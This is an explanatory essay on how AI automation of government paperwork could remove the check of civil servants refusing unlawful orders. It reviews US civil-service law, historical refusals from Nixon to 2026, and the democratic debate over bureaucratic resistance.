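# AI in the civil service and officials' refusal of unlawful orders

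## What counts as refusal by an official, and which official tasks can AI do?

Presidents, prime ministers and other executives depend on officials to carry out their orders, and officials sometimes refuse. Many lawyers and political scientists regard refusal of an unlawful order as a check on executive power, alongside courts, legislatures and the press. Critics see unelected staff overruling the voters. Artificial intelligence (AI) now bears on this old dispute because AI systems can do much of the paperwork through which a government acts. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) warn that, unless the law requires otherwise, such systems will obey political leaders where a human official might have refused.

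### From an order to its effect

Two kinds of official stand between a leader and the public. The elected leadership chooses political appointees and can normally remove them. Career officials get their jobs on merit and stay when the leadership changes.

Suppose a president orders the agency that pays disability benefits to review its cases more strictly. The head of the agency, a political appointee, turns the order into an annual target. Career lawyers check the target against the statute that defines who qualifies. Career policy staff write instructions for the claims examiners, and a manager picks the cases. An examiner then opens one woman's file, reads her doctors' reports, concludes that she can work and signs the decision. A payments clerk stops the monthly transfer, and the agency sends her a letter with instructions for appealing.

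If the agency were instead ordered to review only people in districts that voted against the president, the lawyer would see the problem at once. The manager would have to sort the files by district, and an examiner might notice where all the letters were going. Any of them could refuse, and the agency would need to find someone else to do their part of the work.

Officials also have room for judgment in ordinary cases. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) draw on a long literature to argue that no set of instructions can cover every case, so officials have to interpret them. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal official nonetheless carries out a superior's order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". In return, according to Schmitz and Bryson, officials get secure jobs and bear little blame for what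 they do within the rules.

In the United States, that security dates from the late nineteenth century. Until shortly after the Civil War, people got federal jobs through service to a political party, as the federal judge Jesse Furman recounts in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), a ruling on a prosecutor's dismissal. The Pendleton Act of 1883 freed officials from any duty to give money or political service to a party. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency may remove most career officials "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and must first give them notice and a chance to answer.

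### Four forms of refusal

Refusal, as the word is used here, covers four acts: declining an order, delaying it, disclosing it, or resigning over it.

The plainest form of refusal is declining to carry out an order. In early 2025 Brian Driscoll, then acting director of the FBI, refused to fire agents merely for following an instruction to investigate the January 6 rioters, according to Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025). Most cases are smaller. A Department of Justice brief describes an official named Rainey, who helped oversee a government contract. His supervisor told him to make the contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dropped. Rainey refused on the grounds that procurement rules gave him no power to give such an instruction, and the supervisor took the contract work away from him.

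An official can also refuse by delaying. An examiner might ask for the instruction in writing, or a lawyer might ask for a formal opinion before anything goes out. To outsiders this looks the same as ordinary caution or slowness, so it is safer for the official than open refusal and very hard to count.

An official who discloses an order tells someone who can stop it or wants to, such as an inspector general (a watchdog inside the agency), Congress or a newspaper. O'Keefe and colleagues credit employees who spoke up with exposing scandals including the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

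An official who resigns stops working, but the order still stands. In February 2025, several Justice Department officials resigned rather than drop the corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Another official then signed the papers, according to Brookings, so that colleagues would not lose their jobs.

### Unlawful orders and unwelcome ones

An unlawful order breaks a constitution, a statute or a court order. US employment law also includes orders that break agency rules or regulations. Brookings gives the clear examples of telling a prosecutor to charge someone against whom there is no evidence and telling tax officials to release legally protected information. The stricter disability reviews in the first version of the example are lawful if they stay within the statute, and an examiner has to do them even if the examiner thinks they are cruel and a waste of money.

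Both sides of the American argument agree that disagreement with a policy is no ground for refusing a lawful order. Brookings accepts this, though it wants more officials to know that they may refuse unlawful ones. Scott Kupor, who runs federal personnel policy as director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told reporters, speaking of lawful orders, that officials may disagree with the president's priorities but may not "actively thwart or undermine" them (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026).

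When nobody yet knows whether an order is lawful, US courts have put the risk on the employee. In *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense*, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most federal employment cases, held that staff generally cannot refuse work because they disagree with a superior, and that those who do risk punishment for insubordination. The court doubted that Pedeleose could have worked out whether the investigation he objected to was legal. It also cited an earlier case in which the judges upheld an employee's punishment because the instruction was "not unlawful on its face".

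### What protects and what threatens a US official who refuses

The main protection, section 2302 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, forbids managers to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require the employee to break a law, rule or regulation. It used to mention only a "law", which the Federal Circuit read to mean a statute and not a regulation, so Rainey, who relied on a procurement regulation, lost his case. Congress responded by unanimously passing the Follow the Rules Act of 2017. Its purpose, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 115-30*, was to extend the protection to orders that violate a rule or regulation.

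The same section also protects whistleblowers, on easier terms. An employee who discloses wrongdoing needs only a reasonable belief that the information shows a violation of law, gross waste, abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public. The clause on refusal does not mention reasonable belief, so read literally, it protects an official who is right about the law but not one who makes an honest mistake. An official may take classified information to an inspector general, and in some circumstances to Congress, but the section does not protect giving it to a reporter. The section does not mention delay, and because it restricts what managers do to employees, it offers little to someone who resigns.

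It also excludes the FBI and the main intelligence agencies from the rule on refusal, so Driscoll, whom Brookings cites as an example, was not covered by the protection that Brookings recommends.

An official punished for refusing can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and the case can then go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment. The board can order the agency to reinstate the official with back pay and legal fees. This process takes months even in normal times. According to Brookings, the wait is the main reason more officials do not refuse, since many cannot afford to go without a salary. Many others have never heard of the right, and even some employment lawyers overlook it.

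The threat of prosecution can both encourage and discourage resistance. O'Keefe and colleagues count among the reasons officials resist criminal orders that they may be prosecuted under a later president if they obey. But officials who leak classified material may face prosecution under the current president.

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has weakened these protections by three routes, none of which involves AI.

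One is reclassification. In February 2026 OPM issued a rule creating a new category of career post, Schedule Policy/Career, for officials who influence policy. In June President Trump signed an order that put some 8,000 senior officials into it (Hsu, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*, 2026). They lose the usual removal procedures and the right to appeal a dismissal to the board. Nor do they have the statutory right to refuse an unlawful order, because section 2302 expressly excludes policy-making posts (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). The government argues that the old procedures shielded misconduct, poor performance and resistance to policy. Agencies must still hire for these posts on merit, may not demand pledges of loyalty, and must adopt their own policies against retaliation (Kupor, *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career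 Final Rule*, 2026). But the employing agency will enforce those policies in place of the Office of Special Counsel (OPM, 2026). An official who refuses an agency head's order must therefore take a complaint about the consequences to the same agency or go to court, which Federal News Network reports is still possible in cases of retaliation or discrimination. Eight thousand is a small number in a workforce of about two million, but the change matters more than that number suggests, because senior policy staff turn a president's wishes into instructions.

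A second route is dismissal under the Constitution itself. In July 2025 the Justice Department fired the prosecutor Maurene Comey by email, citing Article II, which vests executive power in the president. She had not refused an order; she alleges that the department fired her because of her father, a former FBI director and an opponent of the president, or because of her presumed politics. Her case bears on refusal because the government argued that Congress may not limit the removal of prosecutors at all. In October 2026 Judge Furman rejected that argument and held the firing unlawful. The department plans to appeal (The Dispute Index, *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful*, 2026). In March, however, the Merit Systems Protection Board had upheld the dismissal of two immigration judges on the theory that the attorney general can fire such officers without restriction.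 The full Federal Circuit has agreed to review that decision (Bloomberg Government, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*, 2026). The law was still unsettled in December 2026, when another court let a similar challenge proceed (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

The third route is through the board. The Supreme Court has let the president dismiss its members, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the court then overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies. The ruling was a step towards the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control the whole executive branch. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects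 the ruling to apply to other commission-style agencies that exercise executive power, including the power to adjudicate claims. Officials who refuse a president's order may therefore have their appeals heard by people the president can fire.

A German official must object to an order of doubtful legality and then usually obey it, whereas an American official may refuse on the spot but bears the risk of being wrong. Under section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Servants Act, an official who doubts that an order is legal must tell the immediate superior and, if that superior insists, the next one up. If the second superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is not responsible for it. The exceptions are acts that violate human dignity and acts that the official can recognise as an offence. The official may demand the confirmation in writing, which creates a record of who gave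 it.

### What AI can do in a government office

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that can answer questions, summarise files and write documents. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It can search a database, fill in a form, send a message and check the result. Whoever deploys a model can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. A benefits agency might use the system prompt to set out how to weigh medical evidence, and the examiner who works with the model might never see it.

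Officials' opportunity to refuse depends on how much of the work the agency hands over to AI. The disability case has four possible versions.

| Degree of automation | What happens to the woman's file | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | The examiner reads the file and decides; the AI writes the letter | The examiner |
| AI recommends | The AI reads the file and proposes to stop the benefit; the examiner decides | The examiner |
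| AI decides with human sign-off | The AI reaches the decision, which takes effect once a named official approves it | The official who signs |
| AI acts alone | An AI agent decides, stops the payment and sends the letter | Nobody who handles the case; only the people who set up, instruct or supervise the system |

A person who could refuse is present at the first three degrees, but what that person can notice varies a good deal. An examiner who has read the file and chosen the outcome knows what she is signing, but an official who approves two hundred finished decisions in an afternoon may find each one reasonable and never learn that somebody selected the cases by voting district. Schmitz and Bryson say that using an AI system is legitimate only if the people who work with it can verify that it is functioning correctly. To know whether to refuse, the official would also need to see what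 instructions the system had received and how the cases reached it.

When AI acts alone, some people in the agency can still refuse. The engineer who writes the system prompt can decline to write it, and the manager who reads it can disclose it, but there are far fewer such people than examiners. An agency can also give AI different degrees of autonomy for different tasks, such as letting it pick cases alone while humans decide each one.

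AI agents in December 2026 can do most of the desk work in the example: read a long medical file, compare it with the rules, write a reasoned decision and enter it in a database. They cannot visit a claimant at home or make an arrest. An AI that can do a task may still lack the authority to do it, because statutes often assign a decision to a particular office and an agency may need a human signature. Government use of AI has lagged well behind both its ability and its authority. In May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues judged that the best AI systems had not yet transformed how the executive branch works, and suggested the limits of the technology and bureaucratic inertia as possible reasons. They saw no lack of government interest or effort.

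## Has refusal by officials stopped unlawful orders?

The warning from O'Keefe and colleagues holds only if human officials refuse unlawful orders and their refusals make a difference. If most officials obeyed anyway, or if presidents could always find someone else, automation would remove little protection. The best-documented cases come from the United States, from the Nixon administration to late 2026. In some, refusal stopped the order. More often it delayed the order or made it public, and sometimes a replacement carried it out within days or even hours.

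### The tax service under Nixon

President Richard Nixon wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to audit his opponents, but his first IRS commissioner, Randolph Thrower, resisted. In 1971 Thrower asked to meet Nixon to warn him that White House staff were pressing for audits of antiwar leaders, journalists and Democratic members of Congress. He never got the meeting, and Nixon fired him, according to Government Executive (2014). On a tape quoted by Tax Notes, Nixon said the next commissioner should "go after our enemies and not go after our friends". He chose Johnnie Walters, a tax lawyer whom the attorney general had recommended as cooperative.

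Walters obeyed one White House order before he refused another. The historian Koncewicz (2014) reconstructs both episodes in *Too Many Nice Guys*, using White House tapes and investigators' files. In the summer of 1972, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman claimed that Lawrence O'Brien, a leading Democrat, had hidden at least $200,000 paid to him by the businessman Howard Hughes. Ehrlichman told Walters's superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, to have the IRS look into it, and made clear that the order came from Nixon. Shultz passed the order to Walters, who obeyed but did not tell his own staff that the White House was interested.

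The staff found that O'Brien had reported the money. Ehrlichman demanded a second look, which gave the same result. He then demanded an interview, which Walters wanted to put off until after the November election. Agents questioned O'Brien in August and learned almost nothing new. Walters later conceded to prosecutors that the IRS "did fold to the pressure by accelerating the interview".

In September another aide, John Dean, gave Walters two lists, one of people working for Nixon's election opponent, George McGovern, and a much longer one of Democratic donors. Dean wanted audits that would "not cause ripples". Walters told him that the result would make Watergate look like a "Sunday School picnic". (Burglars working for Nixon's campaign had broken into the Democrats' offices in the Watergate building that June.) Two days later Shultz looked through the lists and told Walters to do nothing,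 and the audits never happened. Walters locked the lists in his safe and gave them to congressional investigators the following year.

The refusal held partly because of how the IRS was organized. Auditing hundreds of people requires many employees, and a 1952 reform had left the agency with only one political appointee, as Tax Notes explains. Dean complained in a memo that the White House had failed to get Nixon's supporters into the bureaucracy. The White House had more success when it needed only one willing official. According to Time's *More Evidence*, Nixon's aides often went around the commissioners and got tax information from an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree, whom Nixon later promoted. They also obtained a damaging tax report on the brother of rival candidate George Wallace, and somebody leaked it to a newspaper columnist.

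Nixon also ran out of time. He told Dean that Walters would be gone after the election, and he planned to dismiss everyone at the IRS hired by earlier administrations. Walters did leave in the spring of 1973. But within months Congress was investigating the effort, and Nixon's third IRS commissioner, Donald Alexander, announced that he would apply the tax laws without regard to party.

### When someone else will do it

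In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, who had demanded tapes of Nixon's conversations. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissal was illegal.

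The two refusals delayed the order by only a few hours. But the public reacted so strongly to what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre that Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. Jaworski won the case for the tapes in the Supreme Court in July 1974, and Nixon resigned two weeks later. If Richardson had quietly signed the dismissal, the outcry would probably have been smaller.

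The corruption case against Mayor Adams took a similar course. Emil Bove, then the Justice Department's acting second-in-command, told Manhattan prosecutors to drop the charges but leave the department able to bring them again later. Danielle Sassoon, who ran the Manhattan office, was among those who resigned before a colleague signed the request to dismiss the case. In a letter that newspapers published immediately, Sassoon alleged that the administration was trading the dismissal for the mayor's help with immigration enforcement. Adams and the department denied it.

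Judge Dale Ho had no power to make the government prosecute. In April he dismissed the case permanently, so that the department could not pressure the mayor by threatening to revive the charges. No court has found that Bove's order was unlawful, and prosecutors have wide discretion to drop charges. The refusal did not save the prosecution, but it brought the alleged bargain before a judge who could limit what the department gained from it.

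Later in 2025 President Trump wanted charges against two opponents, the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Erik Siebert, the acting US attorney (chief federal prosecutor) for eastern Virginia, did not bring them, and Trump effectively forced him out, according to the Associated Press's *Key prosecutor in John Brennan investigation has been removed from case*. Siebert's hastily installed successor, Lindsey Halligan, obtained both indictments, but a judge threw them out because the government had appointed her unlawfully. Siebert's refusal did not prevent the charges, but it led to the rushed appointment that gave the defendants their winning argument.

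### Threats to resign

Trump fired Comey as FBI director in May 2017, during an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Justice Department then appointed Robert Mueller as special counsel to continue it. In June Trump told the White House counsel, Don McGahn, to call the acting attorney general and have Mueller removed. McGahn refused, and was ready to resign rather than set off another Saturday Night Massacre, according to *Robert Mueller redacted report* (Day, Tucker and Balsamo, 2019). Mueller kept his job. Richardson's resignation had not prevented Cox's firing, but it had shown later officials how much political damage such a dismissal could do to a president.

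Two days after his call to McGahn, Trump asked a former campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, to take the attorney general a message meant to limit the investigation. Lewandowski gave the message to an aide, who never delivered it. Mueller concluded that Trump's efforts to influence the investigation had mostly failed, largely because the people around him "declined to carry out orders or accede to his requests" (Associated Press, *Trump tried to choke Russia probe, oust Mueller, report says*, 2019).

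This finding is often cited as proof that refusal works, and it is good evidence that refusal stopped the attempts to curb the special counsel. But Mueller did not decide whether Trump had committed a crime, so nobody has established that the orders were unlawful. And Comey's dismissal had gone ahead, supported by a memorandum from the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein.

In January 2021 a threat to resign stopped a much larger plan. After losing the 2020 election, Trump pressed the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, to "just say that the election was corrupt + leave the rest to me", according to Common Dreams (2021). Both refused. Trump then considered replacing Rosen with Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the Justice Department's civil division, who had drafted a letter urging Georgia officials to call a special legislative session on the result.

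At a White House meeting on January 3, Donoghue and another official told Trump that all the department's assistant attorneys general would resign if he appointed Clark, and that US attorneys around the country might follow. The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, called Clark's letter a "murder-suicide pact" and also threatened to quit, according to VOA Zimbabwe. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Trump dropped the idea of appointing Clark only at the end of the meeting. In the same episode, Trump got rid of the US attorney in Atlanta, BJay Pak, whom he considered a "never-Trumper" (Talking Points Memo, *Senate Report On Trump’s Attempts To Weaponize DOJ To Overturn 2020 Election*).

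Most of this account comes from the majority staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Senate Committee Releases Report on Trump's Efforts to Overturn 2020 Election* (Klehm, 2021) notes that the staff worked from documents and from interviews with Rosen, Donoghue, Pak and other department officials. The people who refused are therefore among the main witnesses to how much their refusal mattered, and Clark declined a voluntary interview with the committee.

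Trump had a willing replacement in 2021, as Nixon had in 1973, but this time the officials' threat to resign worked, probably because the replacement would have had a harder task. Dismissing Cox took one letter, and dropping the Adams case took one signature. Clark would have had to persuade Georgia's politicians that the Justice Department doubted the election while the department's leaders were resigning, three days before Congress met to count the electoral votes.

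Rosen, Donoghue, Cipollone, McGahn, Shultz and Walters were all political appointees. Several of them could speak to the president in person, and he had reason to fear bad press if they left. A claims examiner or a junior prosecutor has neither advantage. The best evidence that refusal can stop an order outright therefore comes from presidents' own appointees, while much of the argument about the civil service concerns career officials.

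### Prosecutors in 2026

The longest-running recent case is a Florida-based investigation into whether former law enforcement and intelligence officials conspired against Trump. Both its supporters and its critics call it the "grand conspiracy" case. One of its targets is John Brennan, who headed the CIA under President Obama.

In April 2026 the Justice Department took Maria Medetis Long, a career prosecutor in Miami, off the Brennan investigation, which she had been leading. The Associated Press, citing an unnamed source, reported that she had told the department she doubted there was enough evidence for a criminal case. CNN's *U.S. Justice Department removes lead prosecutor from probe of Trump critic* (2026) adds that she had resisted pressure to bring charges quickly. The department called such changes routine.

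Her successor was Joseph diGenova, an 81-year-old ally of the president who had said for years that intelligence officials had conspired against Trump. He resigned in September without having charged anyone. By then his pace had frustrated the department and the White House, according to an unnamed source cited in PBS News' *Prosecutor brought in to lead investigation of Trump foes* (2026). Answering his critics, diGenova told a newspaper that anyone who wanted indictments without evidence had "an ethical problem". He then backed away, saying that there was plenty of evidence and that some people wanted to go faster than the work allowed.

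The investigation continued after he left. That month, *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* (Deese, 2026) reported that Brennan's lawyers expected charges in two separate inquiries. Prosecutors were also still pursuing subpoenas (PBS News, *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas*, 2026). By early November, however, investigators had postponed the grand jury testimony of several witnesses. The US attorney in Miami had also resigned after complaints in Washington about how he managed his office (Associated Press, *2 Justice Department officials resign*, 2026). As of November 20, nobody faced a charge of taking part in the supposed conspiracy.

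Medetis Long's doubts do not fully explain why seven months passed without such a charge. In *The Grand Conspiracy’s Grand Collapse*, the former prosecutor Litman (2026), who regards the case as a collection of the president's grievances, points out that the events of 2016 lie well outside the five-year limit for bringing charges, and says that the government has never explained what crime links the targets. Such a case would go slowly under any prosecutor. But others had balked too. Litman writes that in late 2025 two newly hired prosecutors in Miami reportedly quit rather than join the investigation. DiGenova, who wanted the case to succeed, also brought no charges in five months, so it is hard to attribute the delay to a career official's politics.

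It is also unclear whether anyone gave Medetis Long an unlawful order, since pressing her to work faster or moving her to other cases would not count as one.

On January 7, 2026, an immigration agent, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The following week, six federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned after reportedly resisting an order to investigate Good's widow, according to NOTUS's *Six DOJ Prosecutors Resign After Being Asked to Probe Renee Good’s Widow*. Daily Planet DC (2026) reported that unnamed sources had told several news outlets that Justice Department leaders wanted the prosecutors to look for the widow's ties to activist groups. At least four senior members of the Washington unit that investigates killings by police also left in protest at the handling of the case, according to a broadcast carried by PBA.

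The prosecutors' motives are less certain than the headlines implied. Joseph Thompson, the best known of the six, gave no reason in his resignation email, according to FOX 21's *Prosecutors resigning from U.S. Attorney's Office in Minnesota*. The reported order may have been lawful, since prosecutors can open an investigation on much less evidence than they need to bring charges.

If the unnamed sources are right, the resignations made the order public within days. They did not immediately change the department's position. On the day the six left, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, said there was "currently no basis" for a civil rights investigation of the agent. The office also lost Thompson, who had been leading a large fraud investigation. Having resigned, he had no part in any decision his successors made about the widow.

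### Disclosure and the aid to Ukraine

In the summer of 2019 the Trump White House held back about $391 million in military aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine. Mark Sandy, a career official in the president's budget office, questioned whether the hold was legal. A political appointee took over Sandy's authority to sign the necessary papers, and the hold continued.

In August another career official complained to the inspector general for the intelligence agencies that Trump was pressing Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. On September 9 the inspector general told Congress that a complaint existed, and House committees opened an inquiry into the pressure on Ukraine. The White House released the aid two days later. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, credit the disclosure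 with the sustained attention that led to Trump's first impeachment.

This case is the strongest evidence that career officials can act as a check. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later found that the budget office had broken the law by withholding the money, so the people who objected were not the only ones to conclude that the order was illegal. But members of Congress from both parties were already pressing for the aid, and the White House might have released it anyway. The disclosure also depended on an inspector general willing to pass it on and a House of Representatives controlled by the other party. The Senate acquitted Trump in February 2020, and he fired the inspector general in April.

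Sandy and the complainant both acted inside the government during the same weeks. Sandy's objection only led the White House to change the signatory, whereas the complaint reached people the president did not control.

### Officials who went along

In several of the scandals that O'Keefe and colleagues list as victories for conscientious insiders, other insiders had obeyed. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese civilians. A few soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter crew led by Hugh Thompson landed and rescued some villagers. The American public learned of the massacre about twenty months later. The list also includes Edward Snowden's leaks of 2013, which revealed, among other things, that the National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk for years. Many people had worked on that programme, and a federal appeals court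 found in 2015 that the statute the government relied on did not authorise it. In both cases disclosure led to investigations and reforms, but only after the killings and years of bulk collection had taken place.

Lawyers can make refusal harder by approving an abuse in advance. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, advised that the CIA could use waterboarding and other harsh methods on a prisoner without breaking the law against torture. The agency waterboarded three men. A new head of the office, Jack Goldsmith, withdrew the main opinion in 2004, but his successors wrote others that again allowed the methods. An interrogator who objected in 2002 would have been relying on his or her own reading of the statute and contradicting the government's official interpretation. The law on refusal protects employees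 only when the order really is unlawful, so such an opinion takes away much of that protection.

Other officials comply because they hope to limit the damage. Shultz did so in the O'Brien case, passing on one demand after another while telling Ehrlichman that the IRS had found nothing wrong. Walters thought that Shultz should have blocked the order at the start, and wrote in 2011 that the secretary "liked to please the boss". But because Shultz had not resigned over O'Brien, he was still in office when the much longer lists arrived three weeks after O'Brien's interview, and he told Walters to ignore them.

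### What studies of officials find

Famous refusals are a poor guide to how officials usually behave, and research on larger groups suggests that silence is common. *(Mis)Led by an Outsider* (Story, Lotta and Tavares, 2023) links putting political outsiders in charge of public bodies in Brazil to abusive supervision, and abusive supervision to officials who disengage from their work and stop speaking up. Such officials no longer warn anybody, and though they may slow a harmful policy down, they will slow a useful one just as much.

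Kucinskas and Zylan (2023) interviewed US federal civil servants during Trump's first term for *Walking the Moral Tightrope*. Many felt torn between their duty to an elected president and their loyalty to the law and their agency's purpose. Caution was more common than open resistance. The study covers discomfort with policies and leaders in general, so it cannot show what share of officials would refuse a plainly unlawful order. People who agree to such interviews may also differ from those who decline.

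Governments can make refusal rarer by changing who holds the posts. In 2010, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government dismiss civil servants without giving a reason, and the constitutional court struck it down the next year. Around the start of 2016, Poland's new government ended open competition for about 1,600 senior civil service posts and filled them by appointment. Both changes let the government replace officials who had not disobeyed. Nixon wanted the same power over the IRS but never got it, because civil service rules blocked him and Watergate cut his second term short.

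### Stopping, delaying and exposing

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases. Historians know what Walters did in 1972 because Nixon recorded his own conversations and because Congress and prosecutors later investigated him. The Herald reported at the time that Walters had kept the lists in his safe and that neither he nor Shultz had told the Justice Department about them. If Nixon's second term had gone smoothly, the episode might have stayed secret. Koncewicz chose to write about Republicans who said no to Nixon, so he says less about those who said yes.

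Officials have probably talked many superiors out of unlawful plans in private, and presidents must also have dropped ideas because they expected officials to balk. These successes leave almost no trace. But officials who carried out unlawful orders have an even stronger reason to keep quiet, so the known cases could make refusal look either more or less effective than it is.

Among the public cases, refusal stopped an order most completely when the plan needed many people's cooperation or when a whole leadership threatened to leave together. When the president needed only one signature, he usually got it. Refusal delayed orders more reliably than it stopped them, because finding and installing a replacement takes time, but the delay ranged from a few hours in 1973 to many months in the Brennan investigation. Exposure looks almost universal only because refusals that nobody exposed cannot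 appear in the record. It came within days in the Adams case, but after the killing was over at My Lai.

Refusal therefore most reliably delays or exposes an order, and the outcome then depends on what others do. Jaworski and the Supreme Court recovered the Watergate tapes, judges threw out Halligan's indictments and ended the charges against Adams, and congressional committees took up the complaint about Ukraine. In each case, officials had failed to stop the order themselves but had given someone outside the president's control the time or information to act.

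## Should unelected officials be able to block an elected leader?

The methods that frustrated Nixon's audits work just as well against a lawful policy that voters chose, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials are stalling an illegal order or a legal one. Critics of bureaucratic resistance can therefore ask what entitles officials to decide which of a president's orders take effect, without defending Nixon.

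### The democratic objection

James Sherk worked on President Trump's domestic policy staff from 2017 to 2021. For the America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, he asked other former appointees how career officials had treated them. He bases his argument on the consent of voters, who elect a president to appoint the agency heads who direct everyone else. But political appointees hold fewer than 3,800 of about 2.2 million civilian federal jobs, and career officials keep the rest whoever wins. Voters who dislike a cabinet secretary can vote against the president who chose him, but they can do nothing about a career lawyer who obstructs the secretary's policy. The secretary can do little more. In the 2020 fiscal year, agencies removed a quarter of one percent of their tenured staff.

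Sherk praises liberal officials who voiced their concerns and then carried out conservative policies, and says that faithful staff were a majority or close to it in most agencies. He criticizes the others. When the Justice Department prepared to sue Yale for discriminating against Asian American applicants, appointees asked the section that handles education cases for eight lawyers, and nobody there would work on it. A Labor Department unit of ten to fifteen people asked for so much time to draft one rule that, by an appointee's calculation, each of them would be writing one line a day. Staff at the health department got around a hiring freeze by crossing out start dates and writing in the day before Trump's inauguration.

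Such resistance hurts Republican presidents more than Democratic ones. A study that Sherk cites found twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans in the federal workforce, and three times as many in its senior ranks. If officials obstruct policies they dislike, a vote for a conservative president achieves less than a vote for a liberal one. There is also no agreed limit on resistance. If officials may stall a policy because it is cruel, they could also stall one because it is foolish, and immigration officers could do the same to a president who wants fewer deportations.

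In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices made the argument on constitutional grounds. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one person partly so that people know whom to blame. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a divided executive tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". On this view, officials use the president's power, not their own, so the president must be able to remove them. Otherwise voters would punish a president for decisions he could not control, while the people who made those decisions stayed in their jobs.

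Sherk's examples matter for judging the size of the problem, though not for the principle, and his evidence comes mainly from one side. He relied on the appointees' accounts of career staff they distrusted. *A Conversation with James Sherk, Director of the Center for American Freedom*, in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, credits him with drafting Schedule F, the 2020 plan to make many of those staff easier to fire, so he also had a stake in the answer. *President Trump and the Shallow State* (Pfiffner, 2022) argues that Trump's own appointees resisted him most visibly, and McGahn and Rosen fit that description. Both accounts could be true, because Sherk describes resistance that the public mostly did not see.

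### The defence

Max Weber argued that officials should be hard to dismiss but should obey orders they disagree with. In *Economy and Society* he wrote that a modern official owes loyalty to the impersonal purposes of the office, rather than to a lord as a vassal does, and that secure tenure lets him pursue those purposes impartially and without fear. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) he added that an official who thinks an order wrong should say so but, if the superior insists, should carry it out as if he agreed with it. Weber therefore defends officials who object, but not those who then quietly obstruct. He also worried that officials' expertise and control of information would let them dominate elected politicians, which is close to Sherk's complaint.

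Several American legal scholars give officials a larger role. Neal Katyal argued in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) that Congress had largely stopped checking the president, so the executive branch needed internal checks. He proposed protecting career staff from dismissal, giving agencies overlapping responsibilities so that they would challenge one another, and having an impartial official settle their disputes. Jon Michaels describes a three-way balance within each agency: appointees pursue the president's programme, tenured civil servants hold them to the law and to expert judgement, and members of the public comment on proposals and sue.

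Others are more cautious. In *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018), Rebecca Ingber argues that the bureaucracy is neither a sinister "deep state" nor reliably benevolent. Officials get their influence from particular jobs and procedures, she argues, and the rules that give them influence also limit it. Jennifer Nou's *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019) focuses on officials who openly defy their superiors, much as protesters do in civil disobedience.

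The best answer to Sherk is that voters elect Congress as well as the president. An examiner who follows the disability statute against the president's wishes is applying a law that elected legislators passed. Officials who refuse an order that violates the statute are protecting an earlier democratic decision from a president who has not persuaded Congress to change it.

Conservatives reply that Congress did not write the details of much of what agencies enforce. The Heritage Foundation's *Partisans Miss the Point by Debating the Unitary Executive* (2025) objects that the executive branch now makes thousands of rules a year while Congress passes a few hundred laws. The argument is that if unelected staff must write rules, someone whom voters can remove every four years should at least control them. But the article calls presidential control a second-best solution and would prefer Congress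 to take back its lawmaking power. Katyal also describes his internal checks as second-best. Both want Congress to do its job, but they disagree about whom to trust when it doesn't.

### Three orders to the disability agency

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Suppose again that the president orders the disability agency to cut off claimants only in districts that voted against him. Sherk objects to officials who block lawful policies, but this order is unlawful. Roberts writes that the president is "not all powerful" and cites the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Winning an election does not repeal a statute, so voters cannot have authorised the order, and the examiner who refuses it does not override anyone's legitimate choice. Whether the president may fire her for refusing is a separate dispute.

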